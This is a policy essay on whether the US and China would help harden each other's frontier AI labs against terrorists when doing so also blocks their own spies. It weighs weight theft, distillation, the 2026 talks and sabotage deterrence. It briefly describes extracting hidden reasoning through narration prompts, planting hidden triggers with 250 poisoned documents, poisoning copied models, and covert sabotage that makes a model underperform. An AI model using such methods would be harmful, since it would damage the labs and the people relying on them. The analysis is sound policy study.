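# Why security against terrorists also blocks rival states' spies in frontier AI

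## What thieves and spies want from a frontier AI lab

A frontier AI lab is a company or institute that trains some of the most capable artificial intelligence models of its time. OpenAI and Anthropic are two in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba run comparable efforts in China. Criminals target these labs for something to sell or hold to ransom. Terrorists might want a powerful model to help them plan an attack. Foreign intelligence services want to find out what a rival country's labs have built and, if possible, copy it. Hardening is the general term for changes to a lab's computers, buildings, staff rules and procedures that make theft or intrusion more difficult.

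The United States and China both have reason to keep criminals and terrorists out of every frontier lab, including each other's, because a copied model runs equally well in any country. But they also spy on each other. Strong security also keeps out spies, so a government that helps a rival protect its labs may lose some of its own ability to get information from the rival's systems or staff.

### A very expensive file

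Most thieves would try to steal a model's weights. A modern AI model is a neural network, a large web of simple units that pass numbers to one another, and the weights are the strengths of the connections between them. During training, an algorithm runs enormous amounts of text, images or code through the network and adjusts the weights a little whenever the network gets something wrong. After training, the weights contain nearly all of the model's capabilities.

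A frontier model's weights cost a great deal to produce. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, developing a leading system from scratch takes hundreds of millions of dollars. Yet the finished weights are a file of perhaps a few terabytes, which would fit on a handful of ordinary hard drives.

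Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the lab's customers notice nothing. The only trace may be odd traffic in a log, which helps only if someone reads it. An intelligence service that had stolen a model would also have good reason to keep quiet about it. At least one lab seems to have overlooked this. The Washington Times (2024) reported an account that the consultancy Gladstone AI had heard from an insider, in which a lab's security official saw no cause for concern about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembling the lab's own had appeared.

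The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That is decent evidence that no gang had stolen a leading model and posted it online, because people would have noticed. It is much weaker evidence that no government had stolen one, because many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND separately counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time was permanently leaked, and cites press reports about Meta and Mistral.

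According to RAND, a thief who has stolen a model's weights still needs two things. The first is computing power for inference, which means running the finished model. RAND estimated in 2024 that inference cost under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. A terabyte-sized model will not run on a laptop, so the thief has to buy or rent specialised chips, but that is a far smaller obstacle than training. The second is the architecture, the plan of how the network fits together, which a thief might work out from the structure of the weights.

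Selling public access to a stolen model is harder. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia could not match OpenAI's prices because it lacks the chips and the scale. The thief's gain would come from private use. Unlike a paying customer, the thief can strip out the safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests, and no company monitors the prompts.

### Theft, distillation and publication

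A developer can also copy some of a stronger model's abilities without breaking into the lab that made it or taking its weights. In a method called distillation, the developer sends the stronger model a very large number of questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones.

Hardening does little to stop distillation, because the copiers use the access that labs provide to customers. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse Chinese firms of distilling US models through ordinary programming interfaces, resellers and shared subscriptions. China has warned of countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain its models, as Martindale reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).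 The US agencies want labs to watch for suspicious accounts, alter the answers that suspected copiers receive, and share information with other companies. RAND includes blocking distillation attempts in its list of protective measures, so a thorough security programme would address some of the problem. But even a lab that secured its weights perfectly could still have its model's abilities copied this way for as long as it sold access.

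The third route is deliberate publication, in which a developer lets anyone download the weights of what is then called an open-weight model. Nobody can reverse the release, because copies survive elsewhere even if a website removes the file. Users can also undo the safeguards on their own machines. RAND observes that guarding particular copies of a published model has no value.

Open-weight release matters for the US–China case because China has embraced it, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The best open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). A terrorist group that fails to steal today's leading model may therefore be able to download something close to it next year, free and legally. Hardening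 protects the closed models that are ahead of the best open ones. Their lead may be short, but they are the most capable models in existence, and their developers have chosen not to publish them.

### What a foreign service is looking for

The weights are a state's first target too, and they are worth more to a state because it has data centres, or can get them, and could use a stolen model across its armed forces and industry. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) estimates that an adversary that stole the weights could erase potentially years of technological advantage.

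Thieves and spies also want a lab's training methods. Lisa Thiergart co-leads a group that plans how US labs could withstand the strongest state attackers. In *Security*, a conference talk, Thiergart (2025) said these methods are much harder to protect than weights because the secret may be a couple of lines of code. RAND suggests, among other measures, keeping the weights on a server that returns no more than 400 kilobytes an hour to researchers. At that rate, copying a terabyte would take about 285 years, while a page of code would take less than a minute. An engineer who has read the page can also remember it. More people have to know the methods, too, because they can't improve a model without understanding how it works. As an example of the risk, Thiergart cites an engineer at Google who took more than 500 documents on chip design.

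An intelligence service will also want to know how far ahead the other side is. Public test scores show how well released models perform, but not what a lab is training now, how much computing power it has set aside for the next model, or how soon its researchers expect a dangerous ability to appear. A government deciding whether to race or to bargain would value those facts highly. It does not need the weights to learn them, since staff calendars, chat messages or an overheard meeting might be enough. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. That hacker would have been well placed to find such facts.

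An intruder could also sabotage a lab by corrupting the data that a model learns from or tampering with the model itself, perhaps subtly enough that it merely underperforms and wastes its owner's time. Thiergart expects sabotage to become more tempting as rivals draw level and AI systems take over more of AI research. If each advance then speeds up the next, a setback of weeks might put one side permanently behind. Thiergart admits that how long a lab would need to recover is unknown. Even so, the possibility of a lasting setback gives an intelligence service a motive to get into a rival's lab early and wait, in case its government later wants to sabotage it.

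A ransomware gang wants money, which it gets by locking up or stealing data and demanding payment. Stolen model weights would give it strong leverage over a lab. If the lab refused to pay and the gang posted the weights, they would become openly available without the developer's consent. A terrorist group wants what the model can do without its safeguards, which may include helping to make biological or chemical weapons. In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

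Criminal gangs and terrorist groups have little use for a lab's research schedule. Training secrets are also of little use to them without a data centre, unless they can find a buyer, quite possibly a government. Gangs, terrorists and spies would all want the model weights, but they would do different things with them. A gang may publish the weights, a terrorist group would use them, and an intelligence service would probably guard its copy closely.

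### One measure, two intruders

If 1,000 employees at a lab can reach the weights, an attacker can try to get in through any of them. A ransomware gang might trick one into typing a password on a fake login page. A foreign service could do the same, but it could also bribe an employee, threaten the employee's family, or get its own agent hired. In a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had already applied for jobs there, and that state-backed actors might pressure staff after they joined (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

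Suppose the lab cuts the number of employees with access from 1,000 to 50. To use invented numbers, say the gang has a chance *p* of one in a thousand each year of capturing any given employee's access, and that the chances are independent. With *n* employees, the gang captures at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about 63 percent for 1,000 people and about 5 percent for 50. If the foreign service's chance per person is ten times higher, its overall chance falls from near certainty to about 40 percent. Both chances drop sharply, the gang's by a larger proportion. The calculation probably overstates the protection against the service, which can study 50 people far more closely than 1,000.

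RAND proposed a set of security measures against crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist organisations and disloyal employees. Under these measures, at most 50 people may work directly with the weights, on an isolated network, and only 20 may make copies. Another 100 may run their own code on the weights through a channel that limits how much data comes out. RAND reasons that measures against untrustworthy insiders also reduce the risk from outsiders who pose as insiders or take over their devices. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about these limits. Some thought the weights could never be secure unless the lab cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut unnecessary or unworkable.

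Other measures also work against both criminals and spies. RAND recommends that labs search their premises about once a month for unauthorised devices. Such a search could find a criminal's device on the network or a spy's hidden microphone. Constantin lists a bug in an OpenAI meeting room among the episodes behind Silicon Valley's new interest in espionage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety policy, which says its controls are meant to make theft extremely difficult for "non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors".

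The intelligence service in the example could still spy on the lab after the lab cuts the list of people who can reach the weights. The cut doesn't protect the chat system, and the several hundred employees who lose access still know how the lab trains its models and when the next one is due. A government that helped its rival make that one cut would give up part of its chance of stealing the model but keep much of its chance of learning about it. It would give up more if it also helped with the monthly searches, the staff vetting and the monitoring of internal networks. The case for cooperation then depends on whether keeping terrorists away from the weights matters more than that loss.

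## The case that rivals share an interest in keeping models from terrorists

People who think terrorists are the greater worry often reason from nuclear weapons. Washington and Moscow spent the Cold War preparing to destroy each other, but neither wanted a terrorist group to get a bomb. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies the same reasoning to AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was running Scale AI, a supplier of training data, when the paper came out. Their premise is that "all nations have an interest in limiting the AI capabilities of terrorists". They expect AI to help small groups make biological weapons and attack power grids or other infrastructure, things only great powers could once do.

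### What the nonproliferation argument asks for

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track the most advanced AI chips, much as they already control fissile material. Governments would monitor chip shipments, count stocks and use features that report a chip's location. Hendrycks and colleagues also want AI companies to detect and refuse malicious requests, as firms that make DNA to order can refuse orders for known pathogens, and states to protect the weights of the most advanced models from theft. These measures depend on one another because a company's refusals do little to stop someone who has stolen the weights, but the thief still needs chips to run the model.

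Protecting the weights is partly ordinary computer security. Hendrycks and colleagues class patching known vulnerabilities (flaws in software or hardware that an attacker can use) as a "tame" problem, one with a clear test of success. They class insider threats and the productivity researchers lose to security measures as "wicked" problems, where each attempted fix can cause new ones. Their wicked problems also include coordinating nonproliferation among countries and watching rival AI projects, the latter because their paper proposes that states deter one another through espionage and the threat of sabotage.

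A government has reason to care about security in its rival's labs as well as its own, because a dangerous model that terrorists steal from either country could threaten it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that terrorists have a 10 percent chance each year of stealing such a model from country A and a 20 percent chance of stealing one from country B, and that the chances are independent. The chance that they get at least one is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 28 percent. If A cuts its own risk to 1 percent and B does nothing, the total falls only to about 21 percent, and nearly all of that comes from B's labs. If B also cuts its risk to 1 percent, the total falls to about 2 percent.

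The situation may be worse than that, because attackers choose their targets. A gang that finds A's labs too difficult can attack B's instead, so better security in A may raise the risk in B. And a pathogen designed with a model stolen in one country could kill people in both. Each government therefore has a strong reason to care about the other's security, even if neither trusts the other.

### American and Chinese scholars on the common threat

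Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought together American and Chinese scholars for a "Track II" (unofficial) dialogue on AI and national security. Four participants wrote essays on whether the two countries could coordinate against the misuse of AI by non-state actors.

In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan makes the case from the American side, arguing that the United States and China have both the means and the duty to act because their labs make the vast majority of the best models. Chan proposes common safety guidelines for releasing models, including limits on what a model will tell users about cyber, chemical and biological attacks. Without common limits, attackers would look for the least restrictive model in either country, which Chan calls "safety arbitrage". The two governments could also share what they know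 about people who have tried to misuse models, including examples of their prompts, patterns of behaviour and possible identities. Finally, Chan proposes a hotline that officials could use to work out who was responsible before anyone retaliated if a terrorist group attacked one country and disguised the attack as the other's work.

O'Hanlon, the other American, supports these ideas but doubts that they are enough. Computers and biology labs lack the large, distinctive sites that help inspectors count nuclear weapons, and states have never agreed on a way to verify the Biological Weapons Convention. O'Hanlon thinks such efforts will probably work only if the major powers act with shared purpose instead of using the technology against one another. The essay ends with the hope that Beijing and Taipei will find an arrangement both can accept. O'Hanlon seems right that a dispute over something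 else, such as Taiwan, could wreck cooperation that both sides want.

On the Chinese side, Qi Haotian writes that preventing such harm is "not a concession to geopolitical rivals" and sets three conditions for cooperation to work. It should address specific dangers, such as AI-enabled intrusion into hospitals or help with pathogen design, and leave out political values. It should grow in small steps, so that each side can test the other "without excessive political or security exposure". It should also leave room for economic development, especially in poorer countries. Qi would begin with each country adopting similar safeguards in parallel, limited technical exchanges between regulators and research institutions, and unofficial exercises in which both sides talk through a scenario.

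Zheng Lefeng, also on the Chinese side, thinks the United States and China cannot keep dangerous AI from terrorists on their own. Nuclear nonproliferation relied on scarce materials and on governments that controlled them, whereas companies all over the world sell AI cheaply. Zheng wants Washington and Beijing to revive their official dialogue, agree on "red lines" for the most dangerous uses, and take them to the United Nations. These steps would aim to keep the most dangerous capabilities, and the inputs needed for them, from non-state actors without restraining either country's own AI development.

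None of the four asks either government to help secure the other's labs or to accept such help. Zheng comes closest, with the remark about inputs, but proposes nothing for the labs themselves. The omission makes sense because the terrorist in these essays is mostly a customer, since, as Chan points out, anyone can use a frontier model for several hundred dollars. Better safeguards or a shared list of suspects would help against a customer, but not against someone who copies the weights and removes the safeguards. So although the essays are good evidence that informed people on both sides see a common enemy, they are weak evidence that either side wants the other's labs to be secure.

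The two Chinese authors also disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues over chips. The American authors' plan for keeping AI from terrorists includes export controls, while Qi warns against broad limits on the spread of capabilities and Zheng against comprehensive technology denial. The state-run newspaper China Daily made the complaint more bluntly in its 12 November editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), which backed dialogue and the prevention of misuse but accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting AI cooperation while restricting high-technology exports to China. Both governments can sincerely want to stop terrorists and still disagree about whether a given measure is aimed at terrorists or at China.

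### The talks of 2026

The two governments had held one official AI dialogue before, in Geneva in May 2024. Zheng says it produced nothing substantive, and blames different views of the threat, different policies and the change of administration in the United States. Trump and Xi agreed at their summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks between the governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai noted that trade negotiators were now mainly coordinating the AI issue, which diplomats and science officials had led before. The trade teams met often and had a working channel. Fudan's analysts expected the AI talks to lean towards trade matters, such as export controls, because trade negotiators were coordinating them.

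Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Bessent proposed a system there for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The Fudan analysts were wrong about this round at least, because the negotiators kept chip export controls out of it. China's state news agency, Xinhua, described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

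Bessent then told CNBC that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue, including an emergency line. According to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, Bessent hoped to start work on protocols that would give both governments a common understanding of the main AI risks, including runaway AI agents and non-state actors. This is about as close as the American side came to the argument Hendrycks and colleagues make. In the same interview, Bessent brought up the attack by runaway OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so the agenda included accidents at the labs as well as terrorists.

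Xi's state visit to Washington followed on 23–25 September, and both governments published what they had agreed. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes the White House fact sheet, which announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits". The two countries would hold the next exchange by November and open a channel for SI incidents. CCTV News' *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) reproduces the Chinese government's list of eight points. The seventh covers the same dialogue on risks and benefits, with a next round in November, and a channel for incidents.

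The most visible difference is the name. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general. The Chinese list uses the ordinary Chinese word for artificial intelligence, and the state news agency Xinhua's English bulletin, *Urgent* (2026), also uses the ordinary term. The difference probably matters little in itself, but it shows that each government felt free to describe the deal in its own way within a day of making it.

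More importantly, neither the Chinese list nor the American wording that Stan quotes mentions terrorists or other non-state actors in connection with AI, and neither mentions securing labs or weights. The White House also did not define an incident. By contrast, the sixth Chinese point reports that police from the two countries had recently worked together on several drug cases and arrested dozens of suspects, so the two governments can evidently give some detail when they do cooperate against criminals.

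Officials and scholars also disagreed about where the dialogue should lead. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In China Media Group's *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心* (2026), Diao Daming, a scholar at Renmin University in Beijing, predicted that the two powers would jointly drive the global governance of AI. The summit as a whole produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), though analysts thought its working groups might help stop disputes from escalating.

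Bessent set out the plans for the November round of US-China AI talks in a speech on the 10th. The two sides would share methods for testing models and set up a direct line for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. A week after the speech, public statements still did not explain who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

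A stolen model might well count as a serious incident, but a government that reported the theft would be admitting to its rival that a lab's defences had failed, and perhaps revealing how. It might prefer to stay silent unless it thought an attack was close. An incident line could limit the damage after a theft, but it cannot get the weights back or make either country's labs harder to rob.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to work together on AI security risks, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety, but BigGo is a news aggregator and its account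 needs confirmation. The next day, Bessent described a narrower agreement that humans must be involved in any major military action. The Reuters story on his remarks, published in AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), doesn't mention the incident line or non-state actors.

It is unclear whether officials also held the promised dialogue round in Shenzhen. On 24 November, five days after the leaders met, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as set for November. The human-control agreement came out of the leaders' meeting, so it doesn't show whether the round took place.

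### From a shared goal to a shared policy

Rival states share an interest in keeping AI models from terrorists. Scholars on both sides argue this, an American cabinet member has spoken of it, and terrorists could steal a model from either country, so each depends on the other's security. But a state that wants models kept from terrorists may still object to strong security at its rival's labs, because that security would also block its own spies.

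Let Δ*p* be the fall in the yearly chance that terrorists get hold of a dangerous model, *H* the harm they would do with it, and *V* the net value of the intelligence that a government loses each year when its rival's labs become more secure. Roughly, the government gains from its rival's hardening if Δ*p* × *H* is greater than *V*. In the example above, B's hardening cut the total risk by about 19 percentage points, so A gains if the lost intelligence is worth less than about 19 percent of the harm. The case for cooperation is strongest when the harm is a pandemic that kills millions, because it is hard to think of any spying worth even 19 percent of that.

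When A decides whether to help B, it should count only the risk that B wouldn't remove on its own. B already has reason to protect its labs, since it doesn't want anyone to steal from them. Suppose B would cut its risk from 20 percent to 5 percent unaided, and to 1 percent with A's help. The help then lowers the risk by only about 4 points, so A should be willing to give up much less for it than if B would do nothing alone. The harm from a theft may also be smaller than it first appears, because open-weight models soon catch up, leaving terrorists with only a head start. A pandemic is bad enough that even a short head start could matter, but nobody has good figures for any of these quantities.

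The value of the lost intelligence is no easier to estimate, and the people who know most about it work for the agencies that would lose it. Bessent's remarks after Shenzhen give some idea of how an American official might see it. He called Chinese models being used in cyberattacks "dangerous", and said the best defence was for American labs to keep their lead. An official who thinks this way has a reason to want Chinese models kept from criminals, and an equally good reason to want to know what Chinese labs will build next. A Chinese official who reads that the American military uses American AI could reason the same way.

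A government can believe everything Hendrycks and colleagues write about terrorists and still reject mutual hardening, in which both countries secure their labs. It would prefer that the rival's labs keep out criminals but not its own spies.

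## The case that espionage defeats cooperation

No government can choose whom its rival's locks keep out. The pessimistic argument about cooperation starts there, and it has four steps:

1. Each state wants information or technology from the other's labs, and spying is the best way to get some of it.
2. Hardening a lab against terrorists and criminals also shuts out the rival's spies.
3. The intelligence that each state would lose is worth more to it than the terrorism that hardening would prevent.
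4. Therefore neither state will help the other harden its labs.

This argument is only about whether rival countries will help each other with security. Each still has strong reasons to protect its own labs, so if the argument is right, each will do so alone and may be quietly pleased when the other does it badly. The argument also has to hold for both countries, because one that gains little from spying on the other might still offer help. Which country has more to lose may depend on which is ahead.

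Court cases and intrusions that investigators have traced can show what states want from each other's labs. A lab could test whether hardening shuts out spies by hiring skilled intruders to attack its defences before and after a change. It is much harder to check how states weigh intelligence against terrorism, because any official estimates are secret. The best substitute is the record of what governments did when they had to choose, for instance when an agency found a software flaw that it could either report or keep for spying. The conclusion that espionage defeats cooperation would be too strong if one rival made even a single serious offer of help with lab security and the other accepted it.

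The argument that espionage defeats cooperation is much weaker if spies have ways in that hardening leaves open. Let *W* be the yearly value of everything a state learns by spying on its rival's labs, and *s* the share of it that hardening would cut off. If the state helps with the hardening, it loses *s* × *W* and gains Δ*p* × *H*, where Δ*p* is the fall in the chance that terrorists get a dangerous model and *H* is the harm they would do with it. Suppose its help would lower that chance by 4 percentage points. If hardening ended all spying, the state would refuse to help whenever its spying was worth more than 4 percent of the harm. If hardening cut off only a tenth of what its spies learn, the state would refuse only when the spying was worth more than 40 percent of the harm.

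### China's reasons to steal, and to hesitate

In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) told a commission that advises Congress on China that Beijing's motives for stealing AI had been limited until recently. Lohn leads a team at Georgetown University that studies AI and cybersecurity. One change was that the best models had become useful weapons, or at least useful tools for finding weak points. An AI system from XBow had found more software flaws than any human on a leaderboard for bug hunters. Anthropic had also kept Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, from general release. A rival can learn a lot about a released model by paying for an account, but China would have to steal Mythos to find out what it could do.

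The labs also hold lists of thousands of newly discovered flaws in other people's software. An intelligence service or a ransomware gang could use such a list to break into systems without running the model that produced it, so protecting the list from the gang also protects it from the service.

*Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, makes a similar case about models that labs use only internally. Some of these help with AI research, so a thief could use them to build the next generation of models.

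Yet Lohn called China's incentives "mixed". American companies are racing to build the most capable system whatever it costs, while Chinese companies, in Lohn's account, compete to reach more users by offering free models that are good enough for many purposes. Beijing blocks American AI services in China, and as of April it had bought none of the AI chips that Washington had recently agreed to let it buy. It may fear relying on technology that the United States could cut off in a crisis.

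An intelligence service that stole an American model would also have reason to fear that it had been tampered with. Lohn cited research in which 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model, and leaked Anthropic code that contained a routine for poisoning models built to copy the company's product.

These seem better reasons to handle a stolen model carefully than to leave it alone. Intelligence officers could study it on an isolated machine, if only to learn what American hackers can now do, without any Chinese company depending on it. Lohn's doubts are a stronger argument against the idea that China would rebuild its industry on stolen weights.

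Former officials made a blunter case to the House Intelligence Committee on 21 July, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Frank Cilluffo, who worked on homeland security under George W. Bush, said China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier model companies. H. R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, complained that the focus on counterterrorism after 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place spies in American firms. He was talking about American budgets and did not discuss Chinese labs, but his complaint is a small piece of evidence about how some officials rank a rival's spies against terrorists.

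Cilluffo inferred what the ministry wants from what would be worth stealing. The inference is sensible, but it doesn't describe anything the ministry has done. The former officials were also asking for more counterintelligence resources, which gave them a reason to stress the danger.

### The distillation quarrel

The most detailed American accusations concern distillation. On 8 September the American security agencies NSA, FBI and CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, they accused DeepSeek of running organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models since late 2024. They also said that DeepSeek's claim to have trained a model for $5.6 million leaves out the cost of the data it obtained this way. Some operators extracted hidden reasoning by asking a model to imagine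 and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. Moonshot allegedly distilled 18 American models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

The agencies were more cautious about Beijing's part, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". CyberScoop's paraphrase, that leaders in Beijing tacitly encourage the practice without directing it, is stronger than the quoted words, since a government can be aware of copying without encouraging it. The difference matters because a company may copy a competitor just to save money. Such copying is evidence of what the Chinese state wants only if officials asked for it or at least want it to continue.

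China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to the full translation in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). The ministry called distillation a neutral method that developers everywhere use, and said American companies had themselves disclosed distilling Chinese models on a large scale. It accused Washington of using its security agencies to protect a few companies' profits.

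The ministry had answered an earlier accusation against Moonshot in July in much the same way. CSET, Lohn's research centre, translated that answer as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*, with a note that the ministry flatly denied the distillation while arguing that both countries do it widely. The denial is hard to assess from outside, but the legal point has some merit. Lohn told the commission that it was uncertain whether American laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage prohibit this kind of distillation. The American agencies also accept that distillation can be legitimate, and object to its scale and the disguises used.

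American politicians have since gone further than the agencies. In a joint report published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models.

The quarrel did not stop the two governments from talking. Reuters' *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology* (2026) warned that the September accusations might complicate the coming meeting between Trump and Xi, but Bessent met He Lifeng 12 days later and the leaders agreed on an AI dialogue that same month. Even the Commerce Ministry's angry reply ended by endorsing dialogue, while threatening countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. This is evidence against a crude version of the pessimistic argument, in which spying prevents all cooperation. It is little evidence against the version above,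 since an incident channel doesn't require either side to give up any intelligence.

Distillation also complicates the claim that hardening would hurt China badly. It requires only customer accounts, so the better it works, the less China loses when American labs harden their security. But it works only on models the labs sell, and Lohn's point about Mythos was that they may hold back the most interesting ones.

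### American spying on Chinese companies

American agencies also have plenty of reason to spy on Chinese labs. They have less need to steal model weights, because Chinese companies publish those of many of their best models. But published weights don't show where a company got its chips, what it plans to release next year or what work it does for the Chinese military.

The best-known American operation against a Chinese technology company became public in March 2014. The New York Times and Der Spiegel reported, from documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had broken into servers at the Shenzhen headquarters of Huawei, a telecoms equipment maker. The agency wanted to find out whether Huawei worked with the Chinese military, and to use Huawei's products to spy on customers in other countries. American officials replied that they did not pass such intelligence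 to American companies to help them compete.

In December 2024 China's national cyber emergency centre accused an American intelligence agency of stealing trade secrets from two Chinese organisations, one working on advanced materials and the other on energy and digital technology. The centre did not name the organisations, so outsiders cannot tell whether the intruders were after AI research.

There is less public evidence of American espionage, particularly against AI labs, but that is not evidence of restraint. Congress takes open testimony about Chinese spies, and American prosecutors publish their charges. No agency announces its own operations, so outsiders depend on leaks and the other side's accusations.

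The September accusations may rest partly on American spying. Anthropic or OpenAI could have supplied records of suspicious accounts, but those records would not show what officials in Beijing knew. The agencies may have learned that from an intercepted message or a source inside a company, or inferred it from the scale of the copying.

### Wanting a model and having stolen one

None of this is evidence that either government has stolen a frontier model's weights. The clearest criminal case is against Leon Ding, a former Google engineer. Feith, in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, told the House Intelligence Committee that a jury convicted Ding in January of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. Ding had copied over 2,000 pages of Google's private material on AI and was setting up a company in China without telling Google. Under American law, economic espionage means stealing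 a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government, whether or not that government asked for it.

Ding took documents, the distillers took answers, and the hacker who broke into OpenAI's messaging system in 2023 took private discussions. All of these are valuable, and Feith warned that a rival with enough answers might reproduce important abilities without access to the weights. But hardening would affect each kind of loss differently. For example, strict limits on who can copy the weights would not have stopped Ding from taking documents.

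The pessimistic argument doesn't need a known case of a stolen model to support its claim that states want each other's AI, but without one, its claim that they would lose a great deal from hardening is weaker. A state with spies already inside its rival's labs loses a working source when the rival improves its security, while a state whose spies have never got in loses only the chance that they will later. Outsiders don't know which of these describes China or the United States, so *W* could be very large or close to nothing.

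### Sabotage as a deterrent

Spying could be far more valuable if it also kept the peace. Hendrycks and colleagues put forward this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which also makes the case for keeping AI from terrorists. They imagine a state that is close to building AI far more capable than people. That state might dominate all the others if it succeeds, or harm everyone if it loses control of the system. Its rivals would therefore threaten to sabotage the project. They could begin with covert operations that spoil training runs, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strike the data centres with missiles. A government that expected this would have little to gain from racing to build superintelligence.

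The paper calls the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. For the threat to work, a state must see enough of its rival's project to know when to act and be able to disrupt it, and the rival must believe that the state can do so.

If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, the possibility of sabotage is the best support for the pessimistic argument. Ordinary spying is worth little compared with preventing a pandemic that kills millions. But a government that could stop a rival from dominating the world might value that power more than preventing a pandemic. It could then take the terrorist threat seriously and still refuse to help close the security gaps its saboteurs would need.

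But the same paper asks labs to protect their weights, patch their software and guard against disloyal staff. To corrupt a training run, a saboteur needs much the same access as a thief, for example through a hijacked account or a bribed engineer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if labs became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable. A rival would know that a government might well hesitate to bomb a data centre over a training run.

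Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial answer. They direct their security proposals mainly at terrorists and other rogue actors, and they want states to have some view into each other's data centres. They suggest that AI inspectors might one day examine a site and report only whether it was building a forbidden system. Such inspectors could provide some of the information that states would otherwise get from spies. They would not let a state disrupt the project, but a state may not always need to get inside the lab to do that. An attack on a data centre's power supply would halt training however well the lab guarded its weights.

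In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the scheme against its critics. They expect capable states to threaten sabotage whenever a rival's project seems to endanger their survival, and rely on stabilising measures to manage the danger.

Critics doubt that states could see enough to make the threat work. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes this its central complaint. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, the launch of a weapon, and that the other side can see the missiles coming. A training run has no such moment, and from outside, a run that will produce a slightly better chatbot may look the same as one that will produce something far more dangerous.

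If the critics are right, access to a rival's labs is worth less than Hendrycks and colleagues suppose, and a government gives up less by helping to secure those labs. A government that does rely on MAIM would want its own saboteurs to be able to enter its rival's labs while terrorists are kept out, which is possible only if the saboteurs can use openings that terrorists cannot.

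## The case for limited cooperation alongside spying

A government can offer a rival narrow help against terrorists and criminals, keep its own best methods of spying, and expect the rival to do the same. Neither side has to promise to stop spying.

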